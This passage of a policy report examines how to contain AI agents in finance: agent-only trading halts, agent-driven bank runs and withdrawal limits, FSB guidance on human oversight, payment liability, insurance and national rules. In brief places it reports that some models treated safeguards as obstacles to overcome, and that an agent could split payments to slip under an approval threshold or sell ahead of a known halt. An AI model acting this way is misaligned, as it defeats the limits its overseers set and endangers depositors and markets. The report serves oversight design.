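Brokers may know more about which orders come from agents. Robinhood, an American retail broker, offers separate accounts for trading by agents. A comparison in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* suggests that it had reported roughly 150,000 of these accounts by September 2026. Robinhood could label orders from them, although it might not know which model each agent uses. Labels would miss orders that people place themselves on an agent's advice. And if agents faced stricter halts than other traders, their owners would have a reason to send orders through ordinary accounts.

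Agents might also learn to sell before a trading halt or kill switch takes effect. They can learn the threshold from the exchange's rulebook, or by trial and error if it stays the same. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model agents tend to expect recent price trends to continue, and act on their expectations more directly than human investors do. Such an agent might well sell early if it saw a price falling towards a known threshold.

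A halt only for agents gives them a stronger reason to rush to sell before it starts than a halt for everyone. When the whole market stops, the fund in the earlier example can't sell, but neither can anyone else, so the price doesn't move. If only agents stop, people and ordinary programs can keep selling, and the price can fall while the agent can't trade. Hidden or changing thresholds, which Tomašev and colleagues recommend for agent markets, might encourage cautious agents to leave at any sign of trouble. This prediction is based only on incentives, but fairly inexpensive simulations could test it before a regulator tried such rules on a real market.

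Stopping only agents would also interrupt their hedges, as the crypto exchanges did. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of E-mini contracts because they are slightly cheaper than the shares in the index, and intends to sell $10 million of the shares a moment later. If the guardrail stops it between the two trades, a further 5% fall costs it $500,000 that the second trade would have offset. In 2010, traders doing this helped absorb the selling in the futures market, although they passed much of it on to shares. Firms that expected a halt to stop them between the two trades would probably trade this way less when it was most useful.

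An exemption for hedging would help, but it would be hard to limit because an exchange usually can't see what a seller owns elsewhere. The order to sell 75,000 contracts in the Flash Crash was a hedge, so an exemption might have let through the kind of order the guardrail is meant to stop. A narrower exemption could let agents finish trades they had begun and cancel old orders, but not open new positions. That would protect an agent that had completed only half of a trade, but not one that needed to adjust its hedge as prices changed.

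A short pause for all traders would avoid much of this. Nobody would need to identify the agents, and if the futures and stock markets paused together, both halves of a hedge would stop at the same time. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest reopening with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at one price, so that fast traders gain nothing by being first. But an auction still needs buyers, and in 2010 they returned within five seconds, which suggests that many were programs. If those programs now relied on the same model as the sellers, the market might reopen with many shares for sale and few buyers.

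## Could limits on agents stop a bank run?

A stock exchange can stop trading for 15 minutes and then reopen, but a bank that stops paying out may never regain its customers' trust. Customers would be unable to reach money they need for rent, and many would take the pause as proof that the bank had failed. A daily limit on what each customer's agent can withdraw would be less drastic because the bank would stay open. How much it would help depends on why depositors are leaving and how much the bank can pay out in the meantime.

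### Why a sound bank can fail

A bank promises depositors their money on demand but lends most of it out for years. A bank with $90 billion of deposits might have $20 billion in liquid assets, meaning cash and securities it can sell quickly at little loss, and $80 billion in loans to homebuyers and companies. Its assets exceed its deposits by $10 billion, so it is sound. But if depositors ask for $24 billion in one day, it is $4 billion short.

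The bank could sell loans, but buyers who have one afternoon to examine thousands of mortgages will offer much less than the mortgages are worth. If it had to sell all its loans at 85 cents on the dollar, it would raise $68 billion. With its liquid assets, it would then have $88 billion, which is less than it owes, so the fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail.

Rising interest rates make a bank more fragile. Suppose it owns a bond that pays $1.50 a year and will repay $100 in eight years. If new bonds pay 4%, nobody will offer more than about $83 for the old one. The bank still gets its $100 if it holds the bond for the full eight years, but if depositors withdraw their money before then, it may have to sell the bond at a loss.

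### How fast people emptied Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its technology customers' money into such bonds. At the end of 2022, it had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly equal to its entire capital. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise new capital.

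On Thursday, customers withdrew about $42 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but regulators closed it that morning. Together, these two official figures equal about 85% of the bank's deposits. Fintech Takes describes depositors rushing to withdraw $100 billion in two days, which mixes the money that left with the money customers were still trying to move. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost about $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

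AI agents played no part in the run on Silicon Valley Bank, in which customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, or more than $1 million a second over ten hours. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* attributes the collapse to interest-rate risk and liquidity pressure, among other causes. BTC-ECHO notes that smartphone banking and social networks sped up the withdrawals. About 94% of deposits were above the insurance limit, and many customers were start-ups that shared the same investors, some of whom told them to withdraw their money.

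### Barr's scenario

In his November speech in Milan, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), Barr described how agents could make a run even faster. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. According to Infobae, he said that if many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before banks could raise cash or regulators could step in.

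Nobody has documented a bank run caused by AI agents. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey for its Financial Stability Report, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk, but the worries CNA lists are cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told regulators in June that agents could have brought down Silicon Valley Bank in seconds. He later told Banking Dive he was thinking of customers who give their agents standing orders to withdraw their money at the first rumour. Only some payment systems could move the money that fast. Many transfers between American banks still go through the ACH network, which processes them in batches and often takes a day or more. A run that fast would more likely go through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, which operates around the clock, every day.

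Most household agents also lack the access they would need to move deposits. Meta's assistant Muse can read balances and transactions at more than 12,000 American financial institutions and apps, but Plaid, which connects it to them, has not announced that Muse can move money, according to World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了*. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said in the same week that they would not let outside agents move customers' money.

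Barr also worried that manipulated inputs could mislead many trading models at once, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Similarly, a rumour planted where agents look for news might lead them all to withdraw money from a healthy bank.

### Leaving for a better rate

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, uses the term "agentic bank run" for a calmer event than a panic, in which AI agents move households' deposits to accounts that pay more interest. The average American checking account pays 0.1% a year, while some online accounts pay up to 5%. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with up to $500. Slok warns that if every household had an agent that pursued the higher rate, banks could lose much of the cheap funding they use for loans.

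An outflow of this kind lacks the main cause of a run, which is the incentive to withdraw before others do. A saver who moves $10,000 to the better account gains about $1.30 a day, and so loses little by waiting a week. The money may also stay in the banking system. SoFi, one of the firms on Slok's list, owns a bank that had $46.8 billion of deposits in June, which ranked it 47th in the country, according to Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty*. Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America, makes a narrower claim than Slok, that the movement of deposits is a real threat to banks' interest margins.

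A search for better rates can turn into a run. When interest rates rise, agents find better offers elsewhere just as the bank's old bonds lose value. The withdrawals then force the bank to sell bonds, which reveals the loss and frightens the remaining depositors. Silicon Valley Bank went through much the same sequence with human customers. In *Destabilizing Digital Bank Walks*, Naz Koont, Tano Santos and Luigi Zingales found that when the Federal Reserve raised rates, deposits left banks with digital platforms faster than they left other banks. Agents would probably strengthen that effect, though the study is about people using apps.

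### A $2,000 limit and 2.4 million agents

Suppose 2.4 million customers of the bank in the earlier example have agents, and each agent can move $10,000. A rumour spreads, and all the agents try to withdraw the money. Without a limit, they request $24 billion on the first day, and the bank runs out of liquid assets after paying $20 billion.

With a limit of $2,000 a day, they can take only $4.8 billion a day:

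| Day | Agents ask for | Bank pays | Liquid assets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $15.2 billion |
| 2 | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 3 | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 4 | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 5 | $4.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0 |

With the limit, the bank is still $4 billion short, but the shortfall is spread across more customers. Without it, 2 million customers get everything and 400,000 get nothing. With it, everyone has $8,000 by the end of the fourth day and 2 million people are each waiting for their last $2,000, which is much easier for a household to live with than getting nothing.

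Four days is also long enough for the authorities to examine the loans, arrange a central-bank loan or find a buyer for the bank. The delay doesn't make the bank's loans worth more. If they were worth only $65 billion, the bank would have had $85 billion of assets against $90 billion of deposits before the run started. That $5 billion gap is 5.6 cents per dollar of deposits. After four days of withdrawals at full value, the same gap falls on the remaining $70.8 billion, which raises the loss to 7.1 cents per dollar for the depositors who stayed, or for whoever insured them.

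As with the million treasury agents, every transfer is authorised and within its mandate. To be safe as a system, the individual limits would have to satisfy a condition that no individual mandate contains:

daily limit ≤ liquid assets ÷ (number of agents × days needed)

For the bank to last five full days, the limit would have to be about $1,667. For 30 days it would be about $278, which would get in the way of paying household bills. The right limit for one customer therefore depends on how many other customers have agents and how much cash the bank has, and both change constantly.

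The condition also assumes that every agent withdraws its money, which may be too pessimistic. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand and colleagues, 2026) summarises simulations in which Q-learning agents were more prone to runs than language models. A bank with both kinds of agent among its depositors would therefore have trouble estimating how much cash to keep ready.

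The bank has to enforce the limit itself, as with any spending limit. According to BTC-ECHO, Barr said that some models treated safeguards as obstacles to overcome. Even if the bank enforces it, a limit that applies only to agents is easy to get around. Agents that can read the news and bank balances can alert their owners, and 2.4 million people can then make the transfers by hand. Customers of the four firms that block outside agents are already in roughly that position.

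A household limit also applies to the wrong depositors. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so the customers in the example have little to fear, provided they or their agents understand the insurance. The companies at Silicon Valley Bank had far more at risk, with $13.3 billion in the ten largest accounts. A limit low enough to slow those withdrawals would also stop a company from paying wages, and raising it enough to allow wages might mean it hardly slowed a run.

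### When a limit makes people leave sooner

Money market funds collect investors' cash and lend it for short periods to governments, banks and companies. Investors often treat them like bank accounts. Under US rules that took full effect in 2016, a fund that lent mainly to companies and banks could charge investors up to 2% on withdrawals, or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, if the assets it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total. The regulator meant these limits to stop runs.

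Suppose an investor has $1 million in a fund whose liquid share has dropped to 32%. Moving the money to a safer fund a day early might cost $40 in interest. Staying might cost $20,000 if the fund introduces the 2% fee. Leaving makes sense if the chance of a fee is above 0.2%, and each investor who leaves pushes the liquid share closer to 30%.

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional funds of this type within two weeks. Lei Li, Yi Li, Marco Macchiavelli and Xing Zhou found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* that money left faster from funds closer to the 30% threshold for charging fees or stopping withdrawals. They concluded that the possibility of these restrictions had made the run worse, even though no fund imposed them. Economists at the Federal Reserve had predicted this effect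 in a 2014 theoretical paper, *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*.

Funds near the threshold also had the least cash, so some investors would have left them first under any rules. But in 2023 the SEC found the evidence convincing enough to remove the link between liquid assets and redemption limits. It also ended funds' power to stop withdrawals temporarily, except when they are closing down, and raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. Institutional funds of this type must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting those withdrawals is negligible. The fee makes departing investors pay the costs they impose on others.

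Such a fee would be hard to apply to bank deposits, because people rely on a dollar in the bank being worth a dollar. The money funds' experience with the threshold is more relevant. The $2,000 limit is less dangerous if it applies every day, because customers have no reason to rush to withdraw before it starts. A limit that a bank announces only in a crisis would repeat the money funds' mistake, and agents could continuously calculate the odds of such a limit for millions of customers who had never heard of the rule. Announcing even a permanent limit in advance could cause a rush, as Linden Lab's ban on banks did in Second Life.

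### Slowing the agents without rewarding the fastest

There are several other ways to slow withdrawals. The table shows how long the bank in the example would last if all 2.4 million agents tried to withdraw everything.

| Rule | Day on which liquid assets run out |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1 |
| 24-hour delay on every transfer | 2 |
| $2,000 daily limit | 5 |
| Random timing, spread over a week | 6 |
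| Equal shares of $3 billion a day | 7 |
| Limit that tightens as total outflows grow | 16 |

A delay postpones the whole outflow by a day without reducing it. It is most useful against false rumours and fraud, because customers can cancel once the bank has shown that the news was fake or that somebody else ordered the transfer. It is less useful if agents can see the queue of waiting transfers, which would be strong evidence of a run.

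The tightening limit in the table lets each agent move $10,000 until the day's total reaches $1 billion, then $2,000 until it reaches $2 billion, and $500 after that. If $500 remains the limit on later days, the bank lasts just over two weeks. Unlike a fixed limit, this one responds to the total, which threatens the bank. But each of the first 100,000 agents can move 20 times as much as each of the last 1.8 million, so every owner wants an agent that withdraws quickly, the same problem the money funds had with their threshold.

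Paying all customers the same proportion of what they request would remove the race to withdraw first within each day. The bank would collect requests until the evening, then pay out at most $3 billion. If requests totaled $24 billion, a customer who asked for $10,000 would get $1,250. Customers would still do better to ask on the first day than on the second, and agents might request more than their owners need to get a larger share. Only the bank, or someone else who sees all the requests, could run such a system.

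Varied timing means agents check their owners' banks at different, randomly chosen moments. This would work well against accidental bunching, such as every agent comparing interest rates at midnight. Savers would lose almost nothing in normal times, so developers might even adopt it voluntarily. In a panic, though, an owner would rather have an agent that reacts at once, and a company could win customers by selling one.

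### Giving the bank more money to pay out

The remaining options strengthen the bank instead of limiting the agents. An extra $4 billion of liquid assets would let the bank in the example pay everyone on the first day. If liquid assets earn two percentage points less than loans, that would cost $80 million a year. International rules already require large banks to hold enough liquid assets to get through 30 days of stress, but these rules are typically based on households withdrawing only 3% to 10% of their deposits in that time. In the example, depositors try to withdraw more than a quarter of all deposits in a day. A bank that held enough liquid assets to repay every depositor at once would have almost nothing left to lend.

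Deposit insurance makes runs less likely because people who know they will be repaid have less reason to withdraw their money. The run on Silicon Valley Bank endangered its depositors until the authorities guaranteed all deposits, including those above the insurance limit. Agents could make ordinary insurance more effective. A company with $5 million could have its agent put $250,000 in each of 20 banks, so that all the money was insured and the company had no need to run from any of them. But agents placing insured deposits might ignore a bank's health and choose whichever bank offered the highest interest rate. Weak banks often offer high rates because they badly need cash, so this could help them grow before they fail.

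Central-bank lending helps a sound bank that can't turn its good loans into cash by the afternoon. The bank pledges loans as collateral and borrows the missing $4 billion. It is much safer if it has pledged the collateral in advance. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged only enough to borrow about $5 billion from the Federal Reserve's discount window, and it could not move enough additional collateral there in time. After the bank failed, the Federal Reserve set up a temporary program that lent banks the full face value of government bonds, so a bank could borrow $100 against the $83 bond in the earlier example.

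Foster told Banking Dive that only the Federal Reserve can stop a run on a medium-sized bank, and that it can't do so using a three-month-old report. He wants banks to show regulators in real time which assets they could pledge, even if a run starts at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. He says big banks have software for this but small ones don't, so he proposes a free, open-source version. Foster overstates the Federal Reserve's role, because the guarantee of deposits also mattered in 2023. But better preparation would help in a run by people as well as one by AI agents.

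Lending quickly makes it harder to judge whether a bank is sound. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that crises may come too fast for case-by-case decisions and suggest emergency facilities that start automatically. An automatic loan would reach the sound bank with $80 billion of loans in time, but it could also go to the bank whose loans are worth $65 billion and help its best-informed depositors withdraw their money at the public's expense. Withdrawal limits and central-bank lending therefore work better together. The limit gives officials a few days to find out whether the bank is sound, and if it is, the loan lets it meet withdrawals.

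### What savers would lose

The simplest way to prevent a run by agents is to ban them from moving deposits, but this would also protect banks from competition. Customers of three banks, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Each percentage point of interest on that money would earn customers $16 billion a year. People and companies couldn't move all of it, since they need some for next week's bills.

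Banks say they keep outside agents away for security reasons. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, asked who would be liable if something went wrong and said the firm blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week. The security concern is real, but a bank that pays 0.1% interest on deposits also has a financial reason to block agents.

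Some banks are building their own agents. JPMorgan is working on a service called Smart Cash that moves customers' idle money, and analysts at Bank of America expect such tools to reduce the risk to banks, according to Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar*. A bank's own agent would probably make a run less likely. But the bank has little reason to let it recommend a competitor's account, and even less to let it warn customers that the bank is in trouble.

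Slowing agents down costs savers far less than banning them. If an agent moves $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 5%, at $2,000 a day, the saver loses less than $3 in interest compared with moving it all at once. Under a ban, a saver who never moved the money by hand would lose $490 a year.

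## Who could require containment, and what have authorities done so far?

A bank that lets each customer's agent withdraw only $2,000 a day may lose customers to a bank without a limit. An authority could impose the limit on both banks, but it may have no power over the agents. They could belong to households and run on software from companies that no financial regulator supervises. International guidance so far mainly covers agents that financial firms themselves use.

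### Who controls each part of the chain

| Authority or company | What it can do | What it can't easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors | Make a bank limit the agents it runs or lets in | Software on a customer's own computer |
| Market regulators | Set rules for brokers and trading venues | Foreign venues and venues without an operator |
| Payment regulators | Set rules on consent, refunds and who may start payments | Transfers between wallets whose owners hold their own keys |
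| Central banks | Set conditions for using their settlement systems | Payments that settle elsewhere |
| AI developers | Change a model they host, or withdraw it | Copies of a model that users have downloaded |
| Card networks | Set rules for card issuers and merchants | Bank transfers and stablecoins |
| Stablecoin issuers | Freeze their own tokens | Other companies' tokens |

Suppose three savers each want an agent to move $10,000 out of a bank at the first bad rumour. The first uses the bank's own assistant, which the supervisor can order the bank to change. The second uses an AI company's agent that reaches the account through a payment firm. In the EU and the UK, a company that starts payments from other people's bank accounts generally needs authorisation, so a regulator can set conditions for the payment firm, though not necessarily for the model's developer. The third runs a free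 model on her laptop and gives it her banking password, and no regulated company supplies any part of that agent.

The bank can still cap what leaves her account, so an authority can contain an agent it has no power over if the money is in a regulated account. If she keeps her savings in a stablecoin wallet and holds the key herself, no bank can cap what leaves it. The issuer could freeze her tokens, but that is much cruder than a daily limit.

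Companies can also fall outside the supervisors' authority. A manufacturer's treasury agent might move more money than a small bank, but the manufacturer isn't a financial institution. Archegos, a large investor, did not have to register with the US securities regulator as an investment adviser because it managed one family's money. Regulators did supervise the banks that financed it, but each bank saw only its own contracts with Archegos, not the similar ones at its competitors. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion. Supervising lenders could fail in the same way if an agent borrows from several of them.

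EU and UK law also gives financial authorities some power over technology companies that many financial firms depend on. An authority might use this power to make an AI developer test how its model reacts to bad news about a bank. But these laws cover services to financial firms, so the developer could sell the same model to millions of households without the test.

Central banks may have their best opportunity to contain agents when they replace old payment systems. Breeden says the Bank of England is leading work on the UK's next retail payment infrastructure and wants it to support payments by agents. The designers could include a field in each payment message that identifies an agent, which would probably be much cheaper than adding the field later.

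### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The most detailed international guidance so far is the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published as a draft on 10 June. It lists 12 practices for financial institutions. Four cover a firm's overall governance of AI, six cover particular uses, and the last two cover cybersecurity and outside suppliers. None is binding, and the FSB describes them as a "menu" from which firms can choose what suits their size and risks.

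The tenth practice, on human oversight, contains most of the advice on agents. A firm would give each agent an identifier and define which actions it may never take and which need a person's approval. The firm would limit the agent's contact with outside systems and other agents until it was confident the contact was safe. For financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft suggests requiring a person's approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. It also suggests keeping agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person would have to execute any payment an agent prepared.

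The draft does not say what the value should be. Suppose a bank's agent prepares 10,000 payments a day, of which 9,900 are for $1,000 and 100 are for $1 million. With a threshold of $100,000, staff would check the 1% of payments that carry 91% of the money. At three minutes per payment, this would take five hours, while checking every payment would take 500 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 people.

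Breeden said in June that it would probably be unrealistic to have a person involved in everything an agent does. The FSB's draft is consistent with that view. It describes human approval of every decision as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and also lists looser forms of oversight, in which people step in only when necessary or set an agent's limits without reviewing its individual decisions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* stresses that the draft accepts the limits of human review at scale. Under the draft, AI may do most of the monitoring in some cases, but the firm and its staff remain accountable.

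An agent could easily get around a threshold based only on the size of each payment by sending $1 million in 11 payments of less than $100,000, so the bank would also need to add up payments to the same recipient. Staff may also stop reading what they approve. The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, but these reviewers might be careless or might have an excellent agent. The bank could find out which by occasionally adding a fake payment that any careful reviewer would reject.

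The final version appeared on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB had strengthened its advice on agents, citing comments on the draft and firms' growing interest in using them. The FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and says more intensive human oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses. A risk-based trigger could catch a $500 payment to an unknown foreign recipient that a $100,000 threshold would miss.

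The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, the FSB warns instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank might therefore need to retest an approved agent after such a change, even if the model is the same.

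It is unclear whether firms will follow the FSB's voluntary advice. The law firm Skadden, in its guide to the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the draft to influence supervisors and recommends that firms compare their own controls with it. GFMA (2026), a financial industry association, welcomed the chance to comment on the draft and praised the FSB's leadership, but that does not commit its members to anything. A supervisor that already has power over a bank could make a suggestion mandatory, but the FSB's text does not oblige it to.

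The larger limitation is that each firm applies the practices only to its own AI. The practices include managing the risk that too many services depend on one supplier, but a bank can't tell how many of its competitors' agents would sell on the same headline. Approval thresholds also wouldn't stop a run by customers' agents. In the earlier example, 2.4 million households each withdraw $2,000 a day through agents that the bank doesn't operate. These withdrawals total $4.8 billion a day, but no single payment is large enough to look unusual.

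### One consent for many payments

Under payment law, who bears a loss depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment. The EU's current payment services directive lets a customer consent to a series of payments in advance and withdraw that consent later. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50, or more in cases of fraud or gross negligence. UK law is similar, with a limit of £35.

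This seems to suit an agent with a mandate, but the EU's security rules suit it less well. For most online payments, the customer has to confirm a specific amount and recipient with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. An agent that picks the shop and price later can't supply the amount or recipient in advance. The rules exempt payments to recipients on a list the customer has approved, repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient, and payments of up to €30 within a cumulative limit. The café owner's agent could buy from a roaster on her list, but she would usually have to confirm an €84 order from a new one herself.

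The Bundesbank's comparison with a direct debit works for limits on an agent but not for refunds. If a company collects more by direct debit than a customer could reasonably have expected, the customer can claim the money back within eight weeks, even though the mandate was valid. That right covers only payments started by or through the recipient. An agent that sends a bank transfer acts for the payer, so the customer would not have a right to this refund.

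In the US, Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, is less favourable to consumers who share access. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority they were given. An AI agent is not a "person" under the regulation, but the company that operates it could be, and it is unclear how a court would decide.

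| What goes wrong | EU and UK | US consumer account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over the account and pays himself | The bank, apart from a small amount | The bank, apart from $50 if the customer reports it promptly |
| The agent exceeds a cap that the bank had agreed to apply | Probably the bank | Unclear, and possibly the customer |
| The agent buys something useless within its cap | The customer | The customer |

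These are the likely results if the customer wasn't grossly negligent. A customer who gave her password to an agent without telling the bank would have a weaker case in the EU and the UK as well. American businesses have less protection than consumers, because Regulation E does not cover business accounts.

Payment rules are changing, though not mainly because of agents. In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on rules that would make payment providers refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank. It is less clear whether customers would get a refund if the fraudster had tricked their agent instead. The Bundesbank wants clear rules for payment decisions that software makes by probability. Breeden said the biggest open questions include consent for multiple transactions and liability for mistaken ones, and that the UK Treasury planned to consult on how payment regulation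 should adapt to agents.

Better refund rules would still do little about a bank run, because companies want their agents' withdrawals to go through.

### Why liability and insurance work better for private losses

Making providers pay for the damage their agents cause could give them a reason to build safer agents, without an authority having to decide which limits are best. A provider could also spread the cost over all its customers. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1,000 through a fault in the agent. If the faults are unrelated, the provider should expect to pay about $100,000 a year, and between $80,000 and $120,000 in most years. It could cover this by charging each customer a little over $10 a year.

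Now suppose that all 10,000 customers depend on one model, and that there is a 1% chance per year of a faulty update that costs each of them $1,000. The expected loss is still $100,000 a year, but the actual loss would be zero in most years and $10 million in a bad one. A provider with $1 million in reserve could cover only 10% of that $10 million. An insurer could pass some of the risk to other insurers, but they might have sold similar policies to customers of the same model.

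Insurers have handled a comparable problem in cyber insurance partly by refusing to cover the worst cases. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers might also exclude a market collapse caused by agents, and governments would then probably have to bear the loss.

Even a well-funded insurer pays only the people it has agreed to cover. Hua and colleagues propose a scheme in which providers deposit money to back their promises, and a claimant must have been involved in the agent's session and registered before it began. A depositor at a bank that fails because of other people's agents would meet neither condition. The scheme also pays only for broken promises, and a bank run can happen without a broken promise.

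Courts would not easily fill this gap. Even if someone could prove whose sale caused a loss, courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm that one stranger causes another. Someone whose pension fell in value because thousands of agents sold shares would therefore have little chance of recovering the money from the agents' owners.

A charge on risky agents would avoid the need to prove who caused a crash. In the first section's example, a company rejected a safer limit because it would cost the company $400,000 a year, although it would save others $2 million. A charge of $500,000 on companies without the limit would change its decision. But the authority would have to estimate the harm in advance, and a small mistake could have large consequences. A bank that can pay out $20 billion in a day survives withdrawals of $19 billion and fails at $21 billion.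 Economists generally prefer a direct limit to a charge when harm rises this sharply past a certain point.

Liability and insurance are still useful for everyday faults. An insurer could refuse to cover agents that can raise their own spending limits, and it would collect data on failures from many companies. It would also need to watch for customers who provoke a fault to get the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its promises even when its user tries to trick it.

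### When one country acts alone

A national limit works best if it applies to something that can't easily leave the country. A daily cap on withdrawals from domestic bank accounts would apply wherever an AI agent runs, because the bank enforces it. Customers who disliked the cap could move their savings abroad beforehand, but many people need a local account for their wages and rent.

Trading is easier to move abroad, which can make one country's rule much less effective. Suppose 40% of the agents in the earlier thin market use brokers in one country, and that country stops them from selling while prices fall. The multiplier drops from 1.5 to 0.9, so the price settles at $80 instead of $23. If a quarter of those agents had already switched to foreign brokers, the multiplier would be 1.05, and the price would keep falling until the agents that could still sell ran out of shares, at about $45.

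If one country limited its agents, others would share the benefit of the calmer market without limiting their own, and might also gain the brokers' business. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to act first, as does each payment company deciding whether to connect agent markets to bank accounts.

A country with a large market has more influence because it can require foreign companies to follow its rules as a condition of access. The US did this when it extended its freezing rules to foreign stablecoins. The Bundesbank is concerned that agent payments are concentrating on a few protocols and platforms, and that Europe depends on foreign providers for them. A European authority could forbid its banks to use a foreign protocol, but it would find it harder to get the protocol changed.

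Domestic limits also do not protect against a crisis that starts elsewhere. Breeden warns that the effects of AI can cross borders through shared technology, global banks and market infrastructure, and calls for cooperation before a crisis. In June 2026, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including in finance, with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, but did not ask for limits on agents.

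The FSB is a natural place to negotiate such limits because it brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others. But when it announced the draft, the FSB (2026) said the practices were not meant to become an international standard. Even if it later decided to set one, the standard could take years to have any effect. Bank regulators agreed on the 30-day rule for liquid assets in 2010, but it did not apply in full until 2019.

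## How do the containment options compare?

The FSB's practices are voluntary, so each authority, bank and developer still has to choose its own limits on agents. No published study appears to compare all five main options, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on separate evidence for each option.

| Option | What it stops | What it misses | Who must cooperate | How quickly it acts | Cost in lost use | Evidence |
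|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent economy | Sudden outflows from agent markets | Losses of outsiders who own agent assets or lend against them | Every company that links agent markets to ordinary money | At once, if the gates already exist | High, because agents need to deal with ordinary businesses | Argued only, with loose precedents in virtual worlds and crypto |
| Spending limits | Large losses through one agent | Many payments that are each within their limits | The bank, card network or wallet provider | Before each payment | Low for shopping, high for company treasuries | Tested on agents, in small tests |
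| Withdrawal of access | Further payments through one provider | Prepaid services, other wallets and human helpers | Every provider the agent could use | Seconds to half an hour after somebody decides | Low for one agent, very high for thousands at once | Borrowed from sanctions and stablecoin freezes |
| Trading halts and kill switches | Selling that feeds on itself | Gradual falls, and sales on other venues | Brokers and all linked venues | Within seconds, if automatic | Low if false alarms are rare | Borrowed from stock markets, and tested on simulated agents |
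| System-wide limits on outflows | A bank or fund running out of cash within hours | Losses on bad assets, and transfers that owners make by hand | All banks, and an authority that sees the totals | At once, if permanent | Low for savers, high for companies | Borrowed from bank runs and money market funds |

The cost column was the hardest to fill in because nobody knows how much people will gain from agents. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) lists agents that help households manage their daily finances and systems that defend against fraud in real time. A cut-off that covered every agent could also disable a bank's fraud defences.

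Containing today's agents may sacrifice less value, because they can waste much of the money they spend. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy data and services for a client, and estimated that the models wasted between $21.00 and $70.80 of every $100. The test deliberately included dishonest sellers, so ordinary waste is probably lower.

### Where published rankings differ

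Three of the sources each emphasise a different control. Tomašev and colleagues treat the design of the agent market as the main defence, alongside safeguards on individual agents, monitoring and regulation. Denton thinks controlling agents' financial access may become one of the most effective ways for people to contain them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends that brokers or trading firms start with an automatic freeze on orders and hard limits on losses.

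The proposals differ mostly because they address different harms. Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with what a network of agents could do together, Denton with an agent that has no physical off switch, and the third paper with a market crash. Only the third paper tests the controls it recommends against alternatives, and only for trading.

Tomašev and colleagues disagree with Gong more directly about human approval. They want people to verify agents' financial transactions before these affect the outside world. Gong considers manual approval of every action unrealistic and would ask for it only for something unusual, such as a new counterparty or a change in the wallet's permissions. Gong's approach seems better for everyday purchases like the café owner's. Neither approach would help much in a crash that is over before anyone can respond.

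### Scenario 1: a faulty model pays the wrong recipients

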